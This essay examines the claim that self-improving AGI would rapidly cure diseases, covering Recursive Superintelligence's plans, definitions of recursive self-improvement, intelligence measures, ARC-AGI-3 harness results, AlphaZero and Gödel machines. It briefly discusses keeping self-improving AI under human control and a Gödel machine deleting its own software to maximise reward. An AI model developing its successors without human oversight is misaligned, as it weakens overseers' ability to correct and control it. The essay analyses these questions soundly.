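# Self-improving artificial general intelligence and the claim that it would speed up medicine

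## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do nearly any mental work people do, about as well as they do it. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Some AI researchers and company heads think that such a system, once it could improve itself, would get better at an increasing rate. They expect the gains to carry over into every science, and medicine to then move fast enough to cure most diseases within years. The idea of a machine that designs machines better than itself goes back to 1965, and in 2026 it became the business plan of a well-funded company.

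Jeff Clune, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, states the medical promise plainly in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes of people who are losing children to leukemia and parents to Alzheimer's disease, and argues that artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, "could give us the ability to cure all diseases". He gives no date, and even with that ability, somebody would still have to test each treatment, make it and get it to patients. His other reasons for the work concern the inevitability and safety of such systems.

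Recursive launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls AI that improves itself the fastest path to superintelligence. It wants to build AI that improves AI, then extend the method to other sciences. GV, the venture firm that co-led the funding, describes the first goal as a system as capable as "50,000 PhDs" working on the science of AI. The team would then apply this "Eureka machine" to new therapies, battery chemistry and fusion physics. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Recursive wants to start with a model that improves its own code because current neural networks cannot carry out basic research on their own. It hopes that this model will discover how to build an AI as effective as human scientists.

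Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, summarizes the argument in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) as "AI is code, and AI can code." He adds that if the company can close that loop properly, it can automate the scientific method itself. But a model is also a very large set of learned numbers, which come from data and computing power, and better code does not by itself supply either. Socher still expects computing power to become the main tool against humanity's gravest problems. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* paraphrases him as saying that the remaining question would then be which disease to cure first.

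Others hold versions of the same view. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, forecast in late November 2026 that AI could automate research, improve itself and speed up work in other fields, as the Greek daily Ta Nea reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a critical essay by Salvaggio (2026), quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of months away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field will follow by 2030. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast that powerful AI could compress decades of biomedical progress into a few years.

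### The four links

Taken apart, the argument has four links.

1. A system that can improve itself at any task differs in kind from a narrow one, which people build or train for one task or family of tasks.
2. The system's self-improvement accelerates progress, because each gain makes the next one come sooner.
3. The progress is general. It reaches the wider range of work that the economy and the sciences need, and does not stop at better AI algorithms.
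4. General capability of that order would speed up medicine, enough to cure most diseases within years.

Each link in the argument could fail even if the earlier ones hold, so the whole argument is less certain than any single link. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41 per cent. If a link fails, narrow AI systems might still speed up medicine to some extent.

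*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that Recursive's system cut the record time for training a small language model to a fixed standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On a different task, the system trained a small model to the previous best result 1.3 times as fast. People had already worked on the speed record for two years, so a gain of under three per cent is harder to get than it looks. But the company also explains that such tasks suit automation because they have clear metrics, little random variation, and scoring programs that engineers can harden against cheating. A training run also gives a score in minutes. Much of biology lacks these advantages, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that the plan would work there, which is what it most depends on.

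### The terms

Writers use the main terms loosely and sometimes interchangeably. The table gives a working definition and an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system that people build or train for one task or family of tasks | A program that plays Go |
| AGI | A system that performs about as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks; definitions differ on how well and on which tasks | One system that could work as an accountant, a translator or a laboratory's statistician, and learn a further job as a new employee would |
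| Self-improvement | A process in which an AI system changes its own weights (the numbers it learns in training), code or training so that it performs better | A Go program that plays against itself and adjusts its weights after each batch of games |
| Recursive self-improvement | Self-improvement in which each gain also raises the system's ability to make the next one | A coding program that rewrites its own code, becomes a better programmer, and so writes a better next version |
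| Intelligence explosion | Very rapid growth of AI capability that recursive self-improvement drives | Several years of AI progress within a single year |
| Superintelligence | A system far more capable than any person, or any large organisation, in nearly all cognitive work | A system that could out-think the whole research staff of a drug company on any problem the staff work on |

AGI is a level of ability and recursive self-improvement is a process, so a system might have one without the other. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* argues that an AI needs to beat people at machine-learning research to improve AI, but can do so without understanding human emotion or writing poetry.

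The Go program in the table improves without recursion, because it gets better at Go but not at training Go programs. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, describes the human species in the same way, as having accumulated knowledge for some fifty thousand years with unchanged brains. The entry also claims that recursion makes each step exponentially larger than the last, but this does not follow from the definition. A system may get better at finding improvements while the remaining improvements get harder to find, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

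The term "intelligence explosion" covers outcomes of very different sizes. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes sixty years of definitions. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish between a growth rate that rises without bound but is always finite and output that becomes infinite in finite time. Ho and Whitfill (2025) mean something far milder, in which several years of AI progress happen in one. A few years of very fast progress, rather than infinite output, would be enough for the medical argument if that progress extended to biology.

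"Superintelligence" has an equally wide range of meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers defines it as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The scenario *AI 2027* requires only that it be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Both definitions are in Cunningham's collection. A forecast that the weaker kind will arrive soon is little evidence about when the stronger kind will.

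### Three things called self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous in almost every news report on the subject. The Associated Press found in September 2026 that leading companies define it differently (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times). Some count any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Much of what the companies now do meets the first definition but not the second.

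In the most modest form of self-improvement, AI tools help human developers, who still choose the problems and judge the results. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that for years, people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

In the middle, AI does most of the research and people supervise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude "leads" a task when it completes the task mostly on its own from a high-level instruction. By the company's count, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in September 2026. OpenAI's "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, is close to this.

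In the strictest sense, a self-improving AI builds its successor alone, and that successor then builds another. Socher accepts only this sense. He considers asking one AI to improve another merely improvement, and says self-improvement requires ideas, implementation and validation all to be automated. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI had not fully automated the process, but might by the end of the year and would no later than 2027.

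The same person may use the term in more than one sense. In June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can design its successor without help, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' own productivity. In an essay with Marina Favaro that month, he used the term only for the maximalist version. Cunningham reprints both passages. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a finer scale, proposed by a Chinese research group, with five levels ranging from development led mostly by people to systems that improve the way they improve themselves.

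Some of the public disagreement comes from this confusion. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of an AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense", but added that self-improving programs have existed for decades. He rejects the strict sense and accepts a looser one, so he and Thickstun barely disagree. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar distinction. It describes AI's help with AI research as a long-standing practice, but calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

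The word "self" is also ambiguous. Self-improvement can mean that a program edits its own running code, or that a laboratory's model helps train next year's model, which is a different system. The essay *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls the first hard and the second easy, and suggests that the first may be impossible with neural networks. Salvaggio argues that a self-improvement loop needs an automatic signal in place of a human judge, and that a signal that works for one task, such as checking whether code runs, may be useless for another.

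The medical argument probably doesn't need self-improvement in the strict sense, because research that people supervise could also accelerate, though supervision limits the pace. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the AP that progress quickens as AI takes over more of the work because AI operates so much faster than people. Human checks then become the slow step, which a company may want. Around the start of December 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to build successors, Ta Nea reported. That wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei had earlier proposed would allow between four and six.

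### From the ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he reasoned, such a machine could improve on its own design. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

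He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make. That includes medicine, since the machine would invent any new drugs. Socher said something very similar in a July 2026 talk transcribed by Conffab, describing a machine that would eventually invent pretty much all of humanity's future inventions.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a clause often left out when the passage is quoted. He also thought that nobody could design the machine without understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, so much of his paper is about memory and meaning. Recursive's founders instead take evolution as their model, and expect open-ended search to find what Good hoped to learn from the brain. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent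 machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. That error does not refute his conditional claim about what such a machine would do, but he gave no reason why each better machine should be able to design its successor as easily as the previous machine did. In 2010, Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which is that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

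Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who worked outside the universities, turned Good's idea into a design goal. In an early mailing-list message, he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. Each redesign makes the AI more intelligent, and it uses that added intelligence to redesign itself again. He wrote that the process would pause when it reached the limits of the available hardware, or when the AI became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology and so build new infrastructure quickly. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent, and advises designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought an extremely fast rise was the most likely outcome as well as the prudent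 one to prepare for. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected improvements to accumulate gradually.

Good and Yudkowsky both put general intelligence first. Good made it part of his definition, and the ability to design machines followed as a special case. Yudkowsky (2002), in a mailing-list reply headed *Re*, guessed that building a seed AI would be 80 per cent building general intelligence, 10 per cent making it self-improving and 10 per cent making it friendly to people. Recursive instead plans to start with skill at AI research and expects generality to come out of it. The company therefore has to show that a machine which is very good at improving AI would also become good at biology, which Good could assume.

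## What makes an AI system general rather than narrow?

Whether a machine that starts out skilled at AI research has become general depends on the measure of generality. Researchers have proposed measuring it by performance across every environment a computer could simulate, by efficiency in learning new skills, or by scores on a list of human abilities. These measures can rank the same two systems differently, so a claim that a model is or isn't general means little until the speaker specifies which measure they are using.

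### Performance across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

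The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen, done and earned so far.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Chess is one. Another is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a right guess. The reward defines the goal.
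- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.

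There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights need another justification.

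A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Agent | Rewards in the three environments | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.4125 |

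With the first set of weights, the generalist scores slightly higher than the specialist. Its lead would be much larger if the specialist excelled only in the third environment, where a perfect result earns just 0.125. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is roughly like that specialist, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight since it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very simple program that only keeps a table of the actions that earned rewards after each observation. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

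The last column of the table shows the measure's main weakness, which is that the result depends on the choice of reference machine. If a different machine needs one more bit to describe each of the two harder environments, their weights halve and the specialist now wins, although neither agent has changed. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits, so mathematicians usually ignore the choice, but a constant of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

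*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores as close to the maximum as one likes. On that machine, one particular environment has a very short description and so gets nearly all the weight. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the favoured behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The same method makes AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises the formula on its own reference machine, score close to the minimum on another.

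Hutter co-authored both the measure and the objection. Excluding the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which they call unnatural, would require a definition of a natural machine. They report that an earlier attempt to define one failed, and that requiring a short translation from some trusted machine only shifts the problem to choosing the trusted machine.

The formula also depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a usable test, so nobody can look up the universal intelligence of a current model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still use the measure, but only as a guide to what happens as the range of tasks grows. They concede that the choice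 of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training AI on as much data as possible from sources that people find interesting. That seems sensible, but human interests, rather than pure mathematics, would then determine which tasks are relevant.

### Why no learner wins everywhere

Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem for search methods in 1997. In a close counterpart for learning, any two learners have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally.

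For example, a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. The eight possible strings have four possible beginnings, and each beginning continues with a 0 in one string and a 1 in another. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about one and wrong about the other. Every rule therefore gets exactly four of the eight strings right, so a rule that looks for patterns does no better than one that always bets against them. A learner that beat all others on every possible problem would have a higher average than they do, which the theorem rules out.

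Leike and Hutter prove a related result that involves no averaging. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a computable environment that, once their actions differ, gives one of them the full reward forever and the other nothing. So no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some.

The reply is that some problems come up more often than others in the actual world. Suppose the four strings with an obvious pattern (000, 111, 010 and 101) each turn up 20 per cent of the time, and the other four each 5 per cent. The rule that looks for patterns is then right 80 per cent of the time, and its opposite 20 per cent. Legg and Hutter give the same answer in their formal setting, where simple environments count for more and the theorem does not apply. They accepted that a broader theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew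 of none.

I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows the claim. An AI that improves itself "at any task" can only mean one that improves at any task with structure it can find, given the data it can get. People are general in this same limited sense, since nobody can learn to predict fair coin tosses. The theorem doesn't settle whether a method that finds the structure in AI research also finds it in cell biology.

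### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher who has also argued against the intelligence explosion, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what a system knows before it starts. Experience is the practice or data it gets. Generalising is difficult when new situations differ a lot from that experience.

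Chollet excludes skill because designers can use unlimited practice or built-in knowledge to make a system that performs very well at one task but cannot do even a slightly different one. For example, three programs might play a new card game equally well, though one learned it in fifty games, another needed five million, and the third was programmed with a winning strategy. All three would get the same score on a test of skill. If the first two started with the same knowledge, the first would score far higher than the second on Chollet's measure, and the third has shown no learning. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, because a more efficient learner can pick up a wider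 range of skills from the same start.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives some credit for quick learning, since an agent that works out an environment early collects more reward. But it doesn't lower the score for what the agent knew beforehand. They consider an agent that is only an impossibly large table of prepared answers, and say they do not care how it works as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet would say that whoever filled in the table had the intelligence. He also rejects a universal scale and wants to compare AI with people on tasks that require similar basic knowledge.

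Critics can reasonably say that this definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. A patient also has no reason to care whether the system that designed a drug learned efficiently. But a system can only make up for inefficient learning with more data. In chess it can get that data by playing millions of games against itself, but it can't run millions of clinical trials, so efficiency may matter more in medicine.

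The definition is hard to apply to language models because people can rarely tell what a model learned in training. A model that solves a problem may have worked it out, or may have been trained on something similar. Testers who follow Chollet therefore try to invent problems that could not have been in any model's training data.

### Checklists of human abilities

The remaining approach is to list what people can do and test a system on each item. Meredith Ringel Morris and others at DeepMind published an influential scheme of this kind, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the scheme as separating depth (how well a system does particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has great depth but hardly any breadth. Genewein and colleagues still define AGI as the scheme's "Competent" level,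 which means performing about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the list much more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores an AI on ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

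| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Verdicts on the same model can differ widely. GPT-4's total was low, but *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper, had taken the model's work on new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law as an early sign of AGI.

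The three kinds of memory account for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. It scored zero for storing new information long-term, which includes remembering a correction from an earlier session. The total is out of date, because OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the models' reasoning has improved a great deal. The memory problem has probably not gone away, since Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the clear practical limitations of current models, along with very long tasks and robust planning.

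Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and nothing on long-term storage would still get nine points for speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Under a stricter rule that scored a system by its weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. GPT-5's total of 57 therefore does not mean that it was 57 per cent of the way to AGI. The choice of weights affects the result, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula, though here the weights are explicit.

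Legg and Hutter raised another objection in 2007, before the checklist existed. Psychologists can infer a person's general ability from a handful of tests because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This need not hold for a computer, which could be a bundle of separate programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on, and next to useless at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the checklist with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that nobody can pass a system by choosing areas that suit it. But it adds that the definition treats breadth as coverage of many areas and doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions.

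Hendrycks and colleagues themselves state the limit that matters for the medical argument. They measure the abilities of a well-educated adult, leave out specialised know-how and physical skills, and do not claim to predict what a system could automate. A model could score 100 and still know less about drug design than a medicinal chemist. However, it would be able to keep learning, which GPT-5 could not, and might then learn the chemistry.

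### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over AGI

The best-known test that follows Chollet's approach is ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve every game, and about 500 members of the public tried them to set a baseline.

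At first, AI models could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the code around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it act in steps. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and the system compressed long conversations to keep them within the model's input limit.

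OpenAI had made the case for the second arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game when its reasoning was kept and the conversation compressed. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's objection to the standard conditions seems fair, since people who play the games don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

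TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's score. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness. This suggests that much of the difference between Astra's scores on the two harnesses comes from memory, the ability on which GPT-5 did worst in the checklist.

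Still, Astra learned the games efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline for each level was the median among players who completed it. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. Astra also invented its own compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, which looks more like working a game out than recalling it. But the action count leaves out what Astra learned during training, and Chollet's definition requires a tester to allow for that.

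A decent case can be made that Astra is an AGI on ARC Prize's own definition, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned an unfamiliar task faster than most people, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, treats the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and have fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals, whereas real work is often open-ended. Genewein and colleagues also consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

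ARC Prize has the stronger argument, because its definition covers any human skill and the games test only a few. A scientist has to decide which question is worth asking, and often waits months for an answer that may be wrong. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

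## Would a system that improves itself at any task differ in kind from a narrow one?

A system that improved its own ability to learn would differ from a narrow one in how many tasks its improvements affect. A better chess program is only better at chess, whereas a better learner might pick up chess, chemistry and AI research more easily. Judging whether such a system would also improve faster requires evidence about AI research itself.

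The argument for a difference in kind runs as follows.

1. When a narrow system improves itself, the gain stays within its task.
2. Learning and research are tasks too, so an AI could get better at them.
3. A gain in the ability to learn or do research helps with every other task, including the search for the next gain.
4. A system that made such gains by itself could therefore move on to any task, while a narrow system would need people to rebuild it.

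It is doubtful that a gain in one ability helps with every task. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself a game, shows why the other steps in the argument are easier to support.

### What AlphaZero improves and what it leaves alone

DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by repeating one loop of play against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and started it with random play, as they describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

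1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore likely continuations, and arrives at better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules decide whether it is a win, a loss or a draw.
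4. The training program adjusts the network's weights, and the next games use the adjusted network.

The adjustment in the last step makes this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search program's move probabilities, p is the network's, and the final term stops the weights θ from growing too large. If the network estimated 0.2 in a game that AlphaZero won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent and the search gave it 60, training pushes the network's figure towards 60.

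After four hours of training, AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. But the formula, the network's design and the search method stayed the same throughout training. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate network for each game, so the one that mastered chess could not play Go.

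*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, but people made that method general. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, turned each Go position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not change the game. The researchers removed this step because it does not work in chess, where pawns only move forward. They also made the program predict the average result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. The new method used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 at Go.

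That redesign is a small example of an improvement in learning ability that helps with several tasks. AlphaZero could not have made it, however long it practised. An AI that could redesign its own learning method would have an ability that AlphaZero lacks, which is the best reason to speak of a difference in kind. But chess, shogi and Go are similar games, all with exact rules and a clear result, so AlphaZero's success with them is little evidence that one improvement in learning would help with both board games and cell biology.

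### Getting better at getting better

Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) distinguishes three ways software can change itself. It can improve within a fixed method, improve recursively, or change without improving, as when a computer virus alters its code to hide from detection.

Improvement within a fixed method soon runs into diminishing returns. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster. If people apply it to its own code, it might, to use illustrative figures, speed itself up by 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and not at all after a few more rounds. The program runs faster but has no new ways to speed up code, so it can work on itself without any lasting acceleration. Yampolskiy draws the same distinction for hardware, where inventing a faster kind of memory makes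 a system better at improving itself but buying more memory does not.

He writes that in theory a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns, but he gives no evidence that anyone could build one, and he knew of no working example in 2015. He also considers it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one. People have already done this for single tasks, since AlphaZero plays far better chess than the people who built it, but nobody has yet done it for the whole range of human abilities.

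A general system also has difficulty measuring its own improvement. Yampolskiy points out that a gain in one area may bring a loss in another, so it can be hard to establish whether a new version is better overall. Even in chess, if a new version wins 51 per cent of its games against the old one, excluding draws, a tester needs about 10,000 games to be reasonably sure that the difference is not luck. A general system would need a test for every ability that a change might have damaged.

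### A program that can rewrite all of itself

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) worked out the most exact version of a system with no fixed parts. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that does the rewriting, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

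The machine runs for a limited lifetime and tries to maximise its utility. In the standard case, utility is the total reward it can expect from the present moment until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

In this formula r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and E stands for the expected value. The machine works like this:

1. People give it a starting program with two parts. One part acts in the world and may be mediocre. The other part searches for proofs.
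2. They also give it axioms, which are statements that it may use in proofs without proving them. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever people know about the environment, the laws of probability, the starting program itself and the utility function.
3. The proof searcher produces possible rewrites. For each one, it tries to prove that switching to the rewrite at a given moment has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present program.
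4. If it finds a proof and there is still time to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software.
5. The new program takes over, and if it still contains a proof searcher, the search continues.

A program can contain a full description of itself, although this may seem circular. A similar example in English is the instruction *Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. Programs can use the same method to print their own code.

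Schmidhuber then proves what he calls global optimality. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that the machine carries out has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This is because the alternative to switching is to keep searching, which includes every rewrite that the searcher would find later. A proof that switching is better therefore covers those later rewrites too.

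For example, suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns one point an hour. The searcher finds a rewrite that would earn two points an hour but would delete the searcher, so switching is worth 200 points. With ten more hours of searching, the present program would find a rewrite that earns three points an hour. Waiting is worth 10 points plus 270, or 280, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch and keeps searching. If the first rewrite left the searcher in place, switching would be worth 20 points plus 270, or 290, and the machine could switch at once.

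A proof of this kind also covers a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second program to improve the first, a third to improve the second, and so on. With such a proof, it could replace its learning rule, search method or hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building a faster computer, because it has proved that this will be worth the time.

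The Gödel machine shows that the idea of a system that can revise every part of itself is coherent. Such a system differs in kind from AlphaZero, which cannot change its own learning rule. The Gödel machine is also general in one sense, since people can give it any goal they can state formally.

A Gödel machine need not become more intelligent as it improves itself. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine changes itself to increase utility, so it would get better at every task only if its utility function rewarded that.

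### Why the proof helps little in practice

The optimality theorem applies to the rewrites the machine makes, but does not guarantee that it will ever make one. In Schmidhuber's example of a starting search, the machine tries out programs that produce proofs and gives longer programs much less time. If there are 20 possible instructions, each extra instruction cuts a program's share of the time by a factor of 20. If the shortest program that yields a useful proof has 15 instructions and runs for a thousand steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about a million years to find the proof. Yampolskiy considers this approach optimal in theory but not feasible in practice.

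Schmidhuber replies that some useful proofs are easy. If a small change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, for instance, the machine can probably prove the change is worth making without working out its exact value. But a faster search is a modest gain compared with a better learning method, whose benefits are much harder to prove.

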